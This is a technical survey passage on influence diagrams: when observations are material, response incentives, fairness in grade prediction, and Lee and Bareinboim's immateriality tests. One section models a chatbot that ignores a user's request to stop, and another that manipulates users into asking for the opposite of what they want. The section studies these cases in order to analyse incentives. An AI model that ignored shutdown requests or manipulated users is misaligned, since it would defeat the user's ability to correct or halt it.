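Another approach is to translate the diagram into an integer program, a problem with a linear objective, linear constraints and some variables that must be whole numbers. For each combination of observations and each available choice, a variable is 1 if the rule makes that choice and 0 otherwise. General-purpose software first solves the problem with fractions allowed, which gives an upper bound on the optimum, and then searches for the best whole-number solution. Parmentier and colleagues found a formulation in which the first step is enough for soluble diagrams,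 and they showed that it is enough only for these.

Hankimaa and colleagues use a formulation with a variable for every complete history, meaning every combination of values of the chance events and decisions. They also adapt single policy updating to give the software a good starting policy. That policy may be only a local optimum, but the software continues until it finds a better one or proves that none exists.

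Terho, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of variables by grouping histories that differ only in what the decision-maker never observes. These histories always lead to the same choices, so they can share a variable. One of their test problems, on turbine inspection and maintenance, has two decisions with three options each and nine chance events, five of which the decision-maker can observe. If every chance event has six possible values, there are about 90 million complete histories but only about 70,000 groups.

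They generated 50 versions of the turbine problem at each of five sizes and gave each formulation an hour and 16 gigabytes of memory per version. With the software's default settings, the average times were:

| Values per chance event | Grouped histories (2026) | Formulation from 2019 | Complete histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 seconds | 0.4 seconds | 6 seconds |
| 3 | 2.6 seconds | 42 seconds | out of memory |
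| 4 | 49 seconds | 10 of 50 solved | out of memory |
| 5 | 303 seconds | out of memory | out of memory |
| 6 | 1,111 seconds | out of memory | out of memory |

The new formulation solved every version to optimality. With different software settings, it took an average of only 322 seconds at the largest size.

In another problem, an oil prospector chooses which geological tests to order and then decides whether to drill. The new formulation solved all 50 seven-test versions in an average of 107 seconds, while the two older ones solved none. With eight tests, the new formulation needed about 30 million variables and ran out of memory. The number of variables grows exponentially with the number of decisions and observed events. The 2019 formulation is faster if the prospector can see the results of earlier tests before ordering the next one, and it does very well on problems that repeat the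 same structure every period, such as the pig breeder's. Terho and colleagues conclude that no formulation is best for every problem.

They recommend deleting nonrequisite arrows before building the integer program, which makes the program smaller. But they warn that such an arrow can matter if the goal is something other than the highest expected outcome, or if there are limits on how often certain events may happen. For example, suppose a contestant sees the result of an irrelevant coin flip and then opens one of two boxes. The right-hand box is worth more, but the rules allow the contestant to open it at most half of the time. If the contestant's policy has to be deterministic, the coin is useful because the contestant can open the right-hand box after heads and the left-hand box after tails. Without seeing the coin, the contestant would always have to open the left-hand box.

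## 2019 to 2021: a complete test for a single decision

Decision analysts looked for useless observations mainly to make their calculations smaller. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), Everitt, Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind wanted instead to predict which information an AI system would use or try to get, so they were interested in hidden variables as well as observed ones. A system may be able to infer a hidden variable from something it observes, or find a way to look at it directly, like a poker player who sneaks a look at an opponent's cards.

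The main example is a system that recommends how many calories a person should eat (D) to maximize their fitness (Y). The right amount depends on how active the person is (U), which the system cannot observe. It can observe the step count from a fitness tracker (Z) and a rough estimate of the distance walked (W), which is based on the step count alone. Apart from the arrows into D, the diagram has U → Z → W, U → Y and D → Y. The criterion confirms the intuition that the step count is useful, that the distance estimate adds nothing to it, and that the system would do better still if it could observe the person's activity.

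### The criterion

Suppose a diagram has a single decision D. Some model makes an observation Z material exactly when the graph contains both of the following:

- a control path, which is a directed path from D to Y;
- an info path, which is a path from Z to Y that is active given D and its other observations.

If the outcome is a sum of several numbers, both paths must lead to the same number in that sum. To test a variable that the agent does not observe, we first add an arrow from it to D. This is possible only if the variable is not downstream of D, since an agent can't observe a consequence of its choice before choosing.

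In the fitness example, D → Y is a control path. The step count Z has the info path Z ← U → Y, which is active because the system does not observe the person's activity U. The only path from the distance estimate W to Y that avoids D is W ← Z ← U → Y, and the step count blocks it. The person's activity has a direct arrow into Y, so observing it could be valuable. If the system observed it, the step count would become immaterial, because U would block the step count's only info path.

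Lauritzen and Nilsson's test for nonrequisite arrows already included these two conditions. They had proved that an observation that fails the test is never material. Without a control path, the agent's choice cannot affect the outcome, and without an info path, the same choice is best for every value of Z, given the other observations. The new result is that every observation that passes the test is material in some model.

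### Copying a hidden bit

Proving the new result requires a model in which the agent does worse when it can't see Z. The first case is an info path with no collider, which either follows the arrows from Z to Y or branches from a common cause U, as in Z ← U → Y. The variable where the arrows start, Z or U, is a fair coin flip with values 0 and 1, and later variables on the info path copy it until the two paths meet. The agent chooses 0 or 1, and the variables on the control path copy that choice up to the same point. The variable where the paths meet is 1 if the coin and the choice match and 0 otherwise, and any variables between there and Y copy the result. All other variables are always 0.

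An agent that sees Z knows how the coin landed and earns 1. Without Z, the agent can only guess. Its other observations can't be on the info path, since they would block it, or on the control path, since the agent sees them before choosing, so they are always 0. The agent therefore earns 0.5 on average. In this model of the fitness example, people are either active or inactive, the tracker always identifies which, and the distance estimate is always zero.

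### Hiding a bit behind a collider

Copying doesn't work if the info path has a collider, because the collider has two parents on the path and can't copy both. The simplest case is Z → W ← U → Y, where the agent sees Z and W and the control path is D → Y. Let Z and U be independent fair coins, and let W be their exclusive-or, written Z ⊕ U, which is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ. The outcome Y is 1 if D = U and 0 otherwise. This is the earlier game with two coins and a lamp, except that the lamp now lights when the coins differ.

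The agent can recover U by computing Z ⊕ W. The table compares this rule with one that copies W. Each row has probability 1/4.

| Z | U | W | D = Z ⊕ W | Y | D = W | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| | | | *average* | 1 | *average* | 0.5 |

No other rule based on W alone does better. W is 0 in the first and last rows, and U is 0 in one of them and 1 in the other. U also takes both values in the two rows where W is 1. Whatever the agent chooses after seeing W, it is right half the time, so losing Z lowers the best expected outcome from 1 to 0.5.

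The choice of exclusive-or is important. Suppose W is instead 1 only when both coins are 1. An agent that sees only W can copy it and be wrong only when Z is 0 and U is 1, so it earns 0.75. If the agent also sees Z, it still earns 0.75, because when Z is 0, W is always 0 and U is a toss-up. Z is informative, since Z = 1 and W = 0 imply that U is 0, but the agent would have guessed 0 anyway. A model like this one would not fill the gap in Nielsen and Jensen's proof.

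A longer info path can have several colliders, for example

Z → W₁ ← U₁ → W₂ ← U₂ → Y.

Let Z, U₁ and U₂ be independent fair coins, let each collider be the exclusive-or of its two parents, and let the agent earn 1 for matching U₂. Then

Z ⊕ W₁ ⊕ W₂ = Z ⊕ (Z ⊕ U₁) ⊕ (U₁ ⊕ U₂) = U₂,

because every coin except the last appears twice and cancels. If the agent sees Z = 1, W₁ = 1 and W₂ = 0, for instance, it can work out that U₁ is 0 and then that U₂ is 0.

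Without Z, the agent knows where the sequence of coins changes value but not the value it starts with. Turning over all three coins changes U₂ but leaves W₁ and W₂ the same. Both sequences are equally probable, so the agent can only guess. The argument works for any number of colliders. If the agent sees only a variable downstream of a collider, the variables in between copy the collider's value. An observation downstream of two colliders can carry two bits.

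Everitt and colleagues published this construction in 2019, using the values 1 and −1, and multiplication instead of exclusive-or. With their numbers, the best expected outcome falls from 1 to 0. In *Agent Incentives* (2021), which combines that paper with a 2020 follow-up, Everitt and colleagues describe their proof of completeness as the first correct one. They add that two other groups (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim; Lee and Bareinboim) independently found the result in 2020. Lee and Bareinboim also treated problems with several decisions, where the constructions can fail because an agent that makes a decision on one of the paths may not pass on the bit.

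It remains unclear how often an observation that passes the test is material. The 2019 paper suggests adapting the result that variables joined by an active path are dependent in almost all models, but the example Y = D + Z shows that no equivalent result can hold for materiality. Carey's 2024 thesis leaves the question open.

### From observations to their causes

In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) argue that the 2019 analysis overstates what shapes an agent's policy. For example, a pilot with a broken altimeter would benefit from knowing the plane's altitude, but the altitude could not influence what the pilot does. They wanted to identify the variables that an optimal agent's choice must depend on, whether the agent sees them directly or only sees their effects.

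A policy *responds* to a variable if setting that variable to a different value would change the agent's choice in at least one situation. A variable has a *response incentive* in a model if every optimal policy responds to it. This definition involves interventions, so it requires a diagram whose arrows are causal.

Carey and colleagues illustrate the definition with a lecturer who is deciding whether to put a lecture online and wants the students to do well in a test. The number of graduate students in the class can have a response incentive, because it affects attendance and the lecturer knows it. The lecturer also knows the reviews of a recent paper, but these can't have a response incentive because they don't affect the test results. Student illness affects attendance, but it can't have one either because the lecturer can't know about it in advance.

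A variable U has a response incentive when every optimal policy responds to changes in U, which can happen only through material observations. Suppose the agent could lose every observation that U affects, directly or indirectly, without lowering its best expected outcome. Then some optimal policy would ignore those observations. Changing U would not change the decision under that policy, so U would have no response incentive.

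Observations may be material only as a group. For example, an agent that has to call a coin may see two exact readings of it. Every optimal policy responds to the coin, although neither reading is material on its own. The revised treatment in Carey's thesis, written with Langlois, van Merwijk, Legg and Everitt, extends both definitions to sets of variables. Neither reading has a response incentive by itself, because an optimal policy can rely on the other, but the two together do.

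The test for response incentives builds on the test for materiality and starts by deleting the arrows into D from all nonrequisite observations. U has a response incentive in some model exactly when a directed path from U to D remains. If no path is left, an optimal policy that uses only the remaining observations can't respond to U.

If a path is left, it reaches D through some observation Z that passes the materiality test. The constructions above then supply a suitable model, with U added as a switch on the way to Z if it is not already the source of the bit that Z carries. The switch is normally on, and the agent always earns 1. If someone turns it off, Z no longer carries the bit, so the agent's choice can match the target only half the time. Under every optimal policy, the choice must therefore change in some situation.

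### Predicting students' grades

Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades. The model receives each applicant's gender and high school, and its developers reward it for accuracy. In this hypothetical population, race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the student's education, and education affects the grade, while gender affects none of these.

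Gender has no information path, so it is immaterial in every model that fits the graph. The school has one, through education and the grade. Race is upstream of the school, so it can have a response incentive even though the system never observes an applicant's race.

Suppose half of the applicants come from one school and half from another. At the first school 80% of students get high grades, and at the second 40% do. The best rule predicts high grades for the first school and low grades for the second, and is right 70% of the time. Without knowing the school, the system can do no better than predict high grades for everyone, which is right 60% of the time. Every optimal policy therefore treats the schools differently. If an applicant would have gone to the other school had they been of another race, they would also have received a different prediction.

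This violates counterfactual fairness, which requires that a decision would have been the same if a sensitive attribute, such as race, had been different. Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy violates counterfactual fairness with respect to an attribute exactly when that attribute has a response incentive. The graph shows only that a response incentive is possible. If 60% of students at the second school got high grades, predicting high grades for everyone would be optimal, and the response incentive would disappear.

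They suggest removing the school from the system's inputs. No directed path then leads from race to the prediction, so race cannot have a response incentive. In the example with 80% and 40%, this lowers accuracy by ten percentage points. A substitute for the school would also still be useful to the system. If the developers later add applicants' addresses, and race affects where people live, the addresses may help the system predict which school each applicant attended, and race could then influence the predictions again.

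For gender, the result guarantees only that *some* optimal policy ignores it, and developers may not end up with that policy. Suppose exactly half of the students at the second school get high grades. Either prediction for them is then right half the time, so a system that predicts high grades for the men from this school and low grades for the women is still optimal, although it discriminates by gender. A system that learns from a small sample may also pick up a chance correlation between gender and grades, in which case its policy need not be optimal. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis assumes perfect rationality, which they considered almost always unrealistic. The developers can avoid both problems by removing gender from the inputs, and the criterion guarantees that this does not lower the best attainable accuracy.

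### Asking a chatbot to stop

Designers usually want a system to have no response incentive on a sensitive attribute, but they do want it to have one on a request to shut down. Carey discusses a chatbot trained to maximise the time a user spends talking to it. The user may or may not value the conversation (U) and may ask the chatbot to stop (Z). The chatbot then decides whether to continue (D).

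Suppose the time spent talking depends only on whether the chatbot continues. The diagram is then U → Z → D → Y. The decision D blocks the only path from the request Z to the time Y, so the request is immaterial, and some optimal policy ignores it. If continuing always leads to more time than stopping, every optimal policy ignores the request.

Now suppose the developers instead reward the chatbot for the user's benefit. In Carey's model, the reward is 1 if the chatbot continues and the user values the conversation, −1 if it continues and the user does not, and 0 if it stops. This adds an arrow U → Y to the diagram, which gives the request the info path Z ← U → Y. If half the users value the conversation and requests are always accurate, a chatbot that follows them earns 0.5 on average. Without the requests, it averages 0 whether it always continues or always stops, so every optimal policy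 now responds to the request.

The info path is not enough to guarantee this. Suppose the chatbot believes that 95% of users value the conversation and that 20% of users ask for the opposite of what is good for them. Out of 1,000 users, it expects 190 to ask it to stop by mistake and only 40 to ask with good reason. It therefore expects continuing after such a request to be worth

(190 − 40) / 230 ≈ 0.65,

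compared with 0 for stopping, so it ignores the request. If only half of users actually value the conversation, 400 out of every 500 requests to stop are justified, and ignoring them has an average value of −0.6. The chatbot ignores the instruction that could have corrected its mistake. Carey describes the same weakness in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a proposal in which an AI system learns a person's values by watching what they do. Such systems may ignore instructions if the person is not fully rational or if the system starts with inaccurate beliefs.

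Even when every optimal policy responds to the request, the chatbot may not obey it. Carey gives the example of a chatbot that manipulates users into asking for the opposite of what they want, then does the opposite of what they ask. It continues exactly when the user values the conversation, so it earns 0.5, as much as an obedient chatbot that doesn't manipulate anyone. Carey therefore defines obedience separately, as shutting down with certainty if an intervention sets the request to "stop".

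## 2020: using the fact that optimal decisions can be predicted

Suppose an agent makes two decisions, D and D′, and chooses heads or tails each time. It observes nothing at D, and at D′ it remembers its choice at D. The outcome Y is 1 if the two choices match and 0 otherwise. The diagram therefore has the arrows D → D′, D → Y and D′ → Y.

The memory of D has no value here, because the agent can plan to say heads both times and earn 1 without remembering D. The same is true in every other model that fits this graph, because the agent can always work out the best pair of choices before it starts.

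Ordinary d-separation cannot establish this because nothing can block the arrow D → Y. Lauritzen and Nilsson's deletion procedure therefore keeps D → D′, even though the diagram is soluble. *Characterizing Optimal Mixed Policies* (Lee and Bareinboim, 2020) introduced a test that can delete D → D′. The test also works on insoluble diagrams, and is based on the observation that a well-planned decision is predictable.

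### Why the agent can do without randomness

The agent can predict D only if D is not random. If it tosses its own coin to choose D and then copies that choice at D′, it also earns 1, but forgetting D would then lower the expected outcome to 0.5. The argument for deleting the arrow therefore needs a guarantee that the agent never has to randomise.

Lee and Bareinboim prove that every diagram has a deterministic optimal policy. If an optimal policy chooses at random for one decision, the options it randomizes between must be equally good when the rules for the other decisions are held fixed. Otherwise, the agent could gain by always choosing the best one. The random choice can therefore be replaced with any one of those options. Doing this for every combination of observations, and then for every other decision in turn, removes all the randomness without lowering the expected outcome.

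The proof holds even if the agent remembers nothing, but it requires the chance events to follow the same distributions whatever policy the agent adopts. Randomising helps in rock-paper-scissors because an opponent who learns your rule can exploit it, but an influence diagram of a single agent's problem has no such opponent.

### Implied variables

Anyone who knows a deterministic policy and everything the agent observed at a decision also knows what the agent chose. The decision is then an implied variable. To find all the decisions that a set S of known variables implies:

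1. Start with S.
2. Add every decision whose observations are all in the set.
3. Repeat the second step until there is nothing left to add.

Lee and Bareinboim write ⌈S⌉ for the result. A decision with no observations enters ⌈S⌉ immediately, even if S is empty. Suppose D₁ has no observations, D₂ sees D₁, and D₃ sees both D₂ and a coin Z. Then ⌈∅⌉ contains D₁ and D₂, and ⌈{Z}⌉ contains all three decisions and Z. The procedure does not infer observations from decisions. Knowing D₃ doesn't imply knowing Z, since the rule for D₃ may prescribe the same choice after heads and after tails.

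When the policy is deterministic, we can check for d-separation using ⌈S⌉ instead of S. Geiger and colleagues introduced this extension of d-separation to deterministic variables in 1990. In the matching game, ⌈{D′}⌉ = {D, D′}. Since D is already known, observing it provides no new information about Y, so the arrow D → D′ has no value.

Adding an implied decision can block a path but never opens one. Knowing a decision could open a path only at a collider, where the path enters the decision from one of its observations. But a decision is implied only if all its observations are known, and a known observation blocks any path that goes through it into the decision.

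Implied variables can also show that a chance observation is unnecessary. Suppose a gardener reads the weather forecast W each morning and opens or closes the vents of a greenhouse (D). In the evening a colleague reads the same forecast, looks at a lamp Z that shows, sometimes wrongly, whether the vents are open, and sets the heating (D′). Plant growth Y depends on the weather, the vents and the heating. The colleague cannot see the vents, so the path Z ← D → Y is active under ordinary d-separation. But the gardener observes only the forecast, so a colleague who knows the gardener's rule can work out the position of the vents from the forecast, without the lamp. The forecast therefore implies D, and D blocks the path.

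This depends on the gardener following the rule without mistakes. If the gardener sometimes forgets to open the vents, the diagram needs an extra chance event between the decision and the vents' actual position. The forecast does not determine that event, so the lamp can become valuable again.

Lee and Bareinboim also show that an agent can replace any remembered decision with the observations behind it. If the rule for D is to copy a coin, an agent that sees the coin at a later decision D′ can work out D. Their algorithm goes through the decisions from first to last and, wherever one decision observes another, replaces the observed decision with that decision's observations. Remembering a decision can therefore help only if the agent has since lost some of the information it used to make that decision.

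### A complete test for a different question

Lee and Bareinboim's Theorem 1 is about an agent that loses some observations but, for each combination of those it still has, makes each choice as often as it previously did on average. By the theorem, if every decision in a diagram has a control path and every observation has an info path, there is a model and a policy for which every such loss changes the expected outcome. Otherwise, no such model and policy exist. Lauritzen and Nilsson's procedure checks the same conditions, and Theorem 1 holds whether or not the diagram is soluble.

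The policy need not be optimal. In the matching game, a policy that chooses D at random and copies it at D′ earns 1. If the agent forgets D but still says heads half the time at D′, it earns 0.5. The expected outcome has changed, so the arrow passes the test, even though an agent free to choose a new policy could still earn 1 without remembering D. Forgetting D can even raise the expected outcome, from 0 to 0.5 for an agent that always names the opposite of D.

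The proof that the conditions are sufficient shows why a fixed policy makes the problem easier. Like the construction for a single decision, the model uses fair coins and exclusive-or, and each decision's rule outputs the exclusive-or of everything it receives. The outcome is then always 1, but its average falls to 0.5 if a decision stops responding to one of its observations. The construction fixes the rules, so they can't change to make up for the missing information, whereas an optimising agent might find a way to do so.

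The technical report behind the paper gives an algorithm for Theorem 1. It makes a single backward pass, like Nilsson and Lauritzen's algorithm for soluble diagrams, but it also works on insoluble diagrams and drops every decision without a control path.

They call a diagram "non-redundant under optimality" if there is a single model in which giving up any observation or group of observations lowers an optimising agent's best attainable expected outcome. The matching game satisfies the condition in Theorem 1 but not this stricter one.

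### Acting as if a signal had its best value

Implied variables are not enough to detect every useless observation. Suppose two guards who cannot communicate each choose the left or right door. The payoff is 1 if both choose left, 0.8 if both choose right, and 0 if they choose different doors. Before choosing, both hear the result of the same coin toss Z, which does not affect the payoff.

The coin could help them coordinate. If both go left after heads and right after tails, they earn 0.9 on average. They would earn less if one guard ignored the coin while the other still followed it. d-separation reflects this, since the first guard's choice D has the info path Z → D′ → Y and the second guard's choice D′ has the info path Z → D → Y. The deletion procedure checks one arrow at a time, so it keeps both arrows.

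But 0.9 is the average of 1 after heads and 0.8 after tails. The guards can agree to behave every day as if the coin had landed heads, which earns 1 without their hearing the result. The same argument works for any signal that both decisions receive and that is relevant to the outcome only through those decisions. The average result over the signal's values cannot exceed the result for the best value, and the agent can build that value into its rules as a constant. Both arrows can therefore be removed without lowering the best achievable result, so neither arrow has value individually.

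The best value of Z sometimes depends on another observation. Suppose both guards also see the weather W, which affects the payoffs and the probability that Z lands heads. They can then agree on one best value of Z for rain and another for sunshine. Both guards need to see the weather, because a guard who didn't would not know which value to assume.

Lee and Bareinboim call this replacement "fixing". Their Theorem 2 combines it with implied variables. Under this theorem, an agent can drop a group of observations without doing worse if they have no bearing on the outcome beyond the agent's own choices and the observations it keeps, and if at each decision the agent can work out suitable values for the observations missing there from those it still has.

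### A worked example

The paper's main example has two decisions and three observations. In the version below, a baker chooses how many loaves to bake (D) after seeing a lottery number Z in the morning paper. A forgetful apprentice writes a note Z′, which may mention the lottery number, the weather and the number of loaves. In the afternoon an assistant sees the weather W and the note, and sets the price (D′). Profit Y depends on the weather, the number of loaves and the price. The diagram has these arrows:

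- Z → D, from the lottery number to the baker's decision;
- Z → Z′, W → Z′ and D → Z′, into the note;
- W → D′ and Z′ → D′, into the assistant's decision;
- W → Y, D → Y and D′ → Y, into the profit.

All three observations have info paths. The weather affects profit directly. The note may reveal how many loaves there are, through Z′ ← D → Y. The lottery number may help the baker predict the note and therefore the price, through Z → Z′ → D′ → Y. The deletion procedure removes nothing, and the diagram is insoluble because neither decision observes the other.

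Let q(w, d, d′) be the expected profit for given weather, loaves and price, and write π for the rules in an optimal deterministic policy. We can break down the probability of each possible day in the order Z, W, D, Z′, D′. The expected profit is then the sum, over all possible days, of

P(z) · P(w | z) · P(d | z, w) · P(z′ | z, w, d) · P(d′ | z, w, d, z′) · q(w, d, d′).

The arrows simplify this. The weather is independent of the lottery number, the baker sees only the number, and the assistant sees only the weather and the note. The expression inside the sum becomes

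P(z) · P(w) · π(d | z) · P(z′ | z, w, d) · π(d′ | w, z′) · q(w, d, d′).

The lottery number now affects profit only through the baker's choice and the note. Let z\* be the number with the highest expected profit. If profit averages 60 after even numbers and 80 after odd ones, for example, z\* is odd. Replacing the average over z with its value at z\* cannot lower the total, which is now the sum of

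P(w) · π(d | z\*) · P(z′ | z\*, w, d) · π(d′ | w, z′) · q(w, d, d′).

Since the baker's rule is deterministic, z\* leads to one particular number of loaves, d\*. The baker can bake d\* loaves every day without looking at the paper, and the expression becomes

P(w) · P(z′ | z\*, w, d\*) · π(d′ | w, z′) · q(w, d\*, d′).

At this point the assistant still needs a note, and it has to be the kind of note the apprentice would write if the lottery number were z\*. The real note won't do, because the real number varies. But the assistant knows z\*, d\* and the weather, and could make up a note with the right probabilities. Making one up at random is unnecessary, though. For each kind of weather w, some note z′\*(w) leads to the highest expected profit, and the assistant can always act as if the note said that. The total is then at least as high as before, and equals the sum over the weather of

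P(w) · π(d′ | w, z′\*(w)) · q(w, d\*, d′).

This is the expected profit of a policy in which the baker observes nothing and the assistant observes only the weather. Neither replacement lowered the profit, so the smaller diagram allows at least as much expected profit as the original. It cannot allow more, because the baker and assistant in the original can ignore the lottery number and the note. Both observations are therefore immaterial in every model that fits the graph.

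The conclusion would be different if the assistant could not see the weather. The note would then give the assistant information about something that affects profit, and no agreement with the baker could replace that information.

### The three conditions

To apply Theorem 2 to another diagram, we first delete everything that fails Theorem 1. We then choose which decisions to examine, which of their observations to keep, and which variables to fix, and we put all of these in an order. The fixed variables must include every observation we want to drop, and can include others. In the bakery, we examined D and D′, kept W, fixed Z and Z′, and used the order Z, W, D, Z′, D′.

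The choice has to meet three conditions:

1. The examined decisions and the kept observations, together with everything they imply, d-separate the outcome from the policy nodes of the examined decisions.
2. For each kept observation, the examined decisions and kept observations that precede it in the order, together with everything they imply, d-separate it from the policy nodes of those earlier decisions and from the variables to fix that precede it.
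3. For each examined decision, all its observations precede it in the order, and nothing downstream of it does.

Each condition justifies a simplification in the bakery calculation. The first means that q depends only on the weather and the two choices, so we can compute it without knowing the lottery number, the note or the rules. The second lets us write P(w) in place of P(w | z). The third lets us replace P(d′ | z, w, d, z′), the probability of the assistant's choice, with the assistant's rule, π(d′ | w, z′).

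The remaining step checks that the agent can work out the values it needs for each decision. For each examined decision, the check starts with the set of observations that the decision will keep. It then repeatedly adds any of the variables to fix whose distribution depends only on variables already in the set, and any decision that the set implies, until nothing changes. The agent can drop the chosen observations if, for every examined decision, the final set contains all of that decision's original observations.

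The baker keeps no observations, so the set starts empty. The lottery number depends on nothing, so we add it, and it implies the number of loaves. The set now contains the baker's only observation. For the assistant, the set starts with the weather, and we can add the lottery number and the loaves in the same way. The note depends only on these three, so we can add it too.

We can also fix hidden variables that the agent never observes. The second condition must then separate the kept observations from these variables too. For example, two observations we want to drop may both depend on a hidden event U. We can first replace U with its best value, as we did with the lottery number, and then fix the two observations given that value.

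Carey and colleagues apply the conditions to the matching game, where D′ is the one decision to examine and D is the one variable to fix. The first condition holds because D has no observations, so it is implied and blocks the path Π′ → D′ ← D → Y, which knowing D′ opens. Under ordinary d-separation, this path would stay open and the condition would fail. The second condition holds because there are no kept observations, and the order D, D′ satisfies the third. In the final step, the set starts empty and immediately gains D, the only observation of D′.

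### Finding the sets and the order

Checking the conditions is fast once someone has proposed the sets and the order. Finding a suitable proposal is harder. Lee and Bareinboim's largest example has four decisions and six observations, and the order includes all ten. Ten variables can be put in

10! = 3,628,800

different orders, though the third condition excludes many of them. Before choosing an order, one also has to choose which observations to keep and which hidden variables to fix.

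In this example, the first two decisions share a group of three observations, the other two share another group of three, and there are ten arrows from observations to decisions in total. With the right order, Theorem 2 removes six of the arrows and leaves each decision with a single observation. Lee and Bareinboim construct a model in which the best expected outcome is 1 with the remaining four arrows and falls to 0.5 if any of them is missing. Theorem 2 therefore removes every arrow that can be removed in this example.

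The two algorithms in Lee and Bareinboim's technical report replace remembered decisions with earlier observations and carry out the deletions for Theorem 1. Neither compares different sets of decisions and observations. To do that, Lee and Bareinboim suggest listing all the possibilities and checking whether their results apply to each.

Causal reinforcement learning uses causal graphs to help agents that learn by trial and error. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) restates Theorem 2 as a two-step procedure. The first step is to choose the sets and the order and write out the expected outcome, as in the second line of the bakery calculation. The second step is to draw a graph instead of calculating what can be worked out at each decision. Each variable to fix gets arrows from the variables its distribution depends on, and each decision gets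 arrows from its observations. We mark the kept observations, then mark any other variable once everything with an arrow into it is marked.

In the bakery, the weather is marked at the start. The lottery number is marked next because it has no arrows into it, followed by the loaves and then the note. The agent can drop the chosen observations if all the variables to fix end up marked and, in this picture, no decision is downstream of a kept observation that is not available to that decision. The lottery number is the only variable upstream of the baker's decision, so the baker doesn't need to know the weather. The marking makes the second step easier to follow, but someone still has to find the sets and the order in the first step.

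Theorem 2 gives a sufficient condition for immateriality, so the observations may still be immaterial if no suitable sets and order exist. Carey and colleagues proved in 2024 that the first condition is necessary for a wide class of graphs, but nobody has shown that the theorem as a whole is complete. Bareinboim and colleagues still describe a complete characterisation as an open problem.

### Choosing which decisions to make

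Lee and Bareinboim developed these tests for agents that also choose which decisions to make. In their setting, each decision variable has a natural mechanism that determines its value if the agent leaves it alone. For example, a doctor who does not prescribe a diet leaves the patient to eat as usual. An agent that takes over every decision can lose information that the natural mechanism uses but the agent cannot observe.

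The paper's opening example has two hidden fair coins, U₁ and U₂, each 0 or 1. The agent can see W, a copy of U₁. Without intervention, D also copies U₁ but with a 20% chance of error, and D′ is U₂ ⊕ D ⊕ W, where ⊕ is exclusive-or. The outcome is 1 if D′ = U₂ or W = 1, and 0 otherwise.

If the agent does nothing, D′ differs from U₂ only when D is wrong, and the expected outcome is 0.9. If it takes over both decisions, it has to guess U₂, and the expected outcome is 0.75. The best policy is to set D equal to W and leave D′ alone. D and W then cancel, so D′ always equals U₂ and the expected outcome is 1. More observations would not help an agent that takes over both decisions, because nothing it can observe carries information about U₂.

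There are 15 ways to choose which of the two decisions to make and what to observe at each. Seven of them contain no redundant decisions or observations. Of these seven, only two can be the best option, depending on the model: setting D after seeing W, or setting D′ after seeing W. Bareinboim and colleagues simulated learning agents on this graph and measured their regret, which is the total reward an agent loses compared with following the best policy from the start. These are the averages over 100 runs:

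| Options the agent tries | Regret |
|---|---|
| The two that can be best | 50 |
| The seven without redundancy | 195 |
| All 15 | 1,135 |
| Always making both decisions | 3,198 |

The first three agents eventually find the best policy, and the ones with fewer options find it sooner. The fourth never does, because the best policy is not among its options.

*Contextual Causal Bayesian Optimisation* (Arsenyan, Grosnit and colleagues, 2023) applies the theory to problems with continuous variables. Bayesian optimisation searches for good settings when each trial takes a lot of time or money, using the results so far to choose the next trial. In one of the paper's examples, the best policy adjusts one variable in response to an observation and leaves a second variable alone, for an expected outcome of 1/3. The expected outcome is less than 1/4 for policies that ignore the observation and 0 for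 policies that control both variables. In experiments with 700 trials each, repeated with 110 random seeds, the paper's method converged to the best policy, while a standard method that always controlled both variables did not. In another example with many variables, using the graph reduced the number of dimensions to search by a factor of 22.

Their program finds the candidate sets of decisions and observations by brute force, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of variables. *The Minimal Search Space for Conditional Causal Bandits* (Simoes, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives a much faster algorithm for a narrower problem, in which an agent controls only one variable, can observe everything upstream of it, and faces no hidden common causes. The algorithm finds exactly which variables could be the best one to control, in time proportional to the size of the graph.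 In sparse random graphs with 500 variables, it ruled out an average of 83% of the variables upstream of the outcome.

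## 2022: a complete test for chance observations in soluble diagrams

Lee and Bareinboim's test deletes some arrows that Lauritzen and Nilsson's older procedure keeps, such as the one in the matching game. Van Merwijk and colleagues showed when the older procedure is enough on its own. It misses nothing if the diagram is soluble and the observation is a chance event:

*Suppose a soluble diagram has an arrow from a chance event Z to a decision D. Some model that fits the diagram makes Z material for D if and only if the arrow remains when we keep deleting nonrequisite arrows until there are none left.*

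Lauritzen and Nilsson had already proved that the deleted arrows have no value. The theorem adds that every remaining arrow from a chance event has positive value in at least one model. This was the first completeness proof for diagrams with several decisions, and for chance observations it fills the gap in Nielsen and Jensen's proof.

The theorem deals with one arrow at a time, and the proof may need a different model for each arrow. As with a single decision, we can test a variable that the agent does not observe by adding an arrow from it to a decision, but the resulting diagram must still be soluble.

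### Why copying a coin is not enough

The completeness proof for diagrams with a single decision used models in which the agent has to copy a coin flip or work out a hidden bit. These models can fail if the agent makes a second decision between the first one and the outcome.

Suppose two players form a team. The first player sees the result Z of flipping a fair coin with sides marked 0 and 1, then presses button 0 or 1 (D). A screen then shows a number Z′ to the second player, who has also seen the coin and names 0 or 1 (D′). The arrows are Z → D, D → Z′, Z′ → D′, Z → D′, D′ → Y and Z → Y.

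The first player's control path is D → Z′ → D′ → Y, and the coin's info path is Z → Y. In the single-decision construction, the variables on the control path would copy the first player's choice, and Y would be 1 if the copy matched the coin. But D′ is a decision, so we cannot stipulate that it copies anything. The first player can press 0 every time while the second player ignores the screen and names the coin. The team still earns 1, so the first player gains nothing by seeing the coin.

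No other model of this diagram would do better. The second player knows the coin, and this blocks every path from the screen to the outcome that doesn't go through D′, so the deletion procedure removes Z′ → D′. Without that link, the first player can't influence the outcome, so the procedure also removes Z → D.

Hiding the coin from the second player would solve this problem, but the diagram would no longer be soluble. The second player would know Z′, a consequence of D, but not Z, so the path Π → D ← Z → Y would be active, where Π is the first player's policy node.

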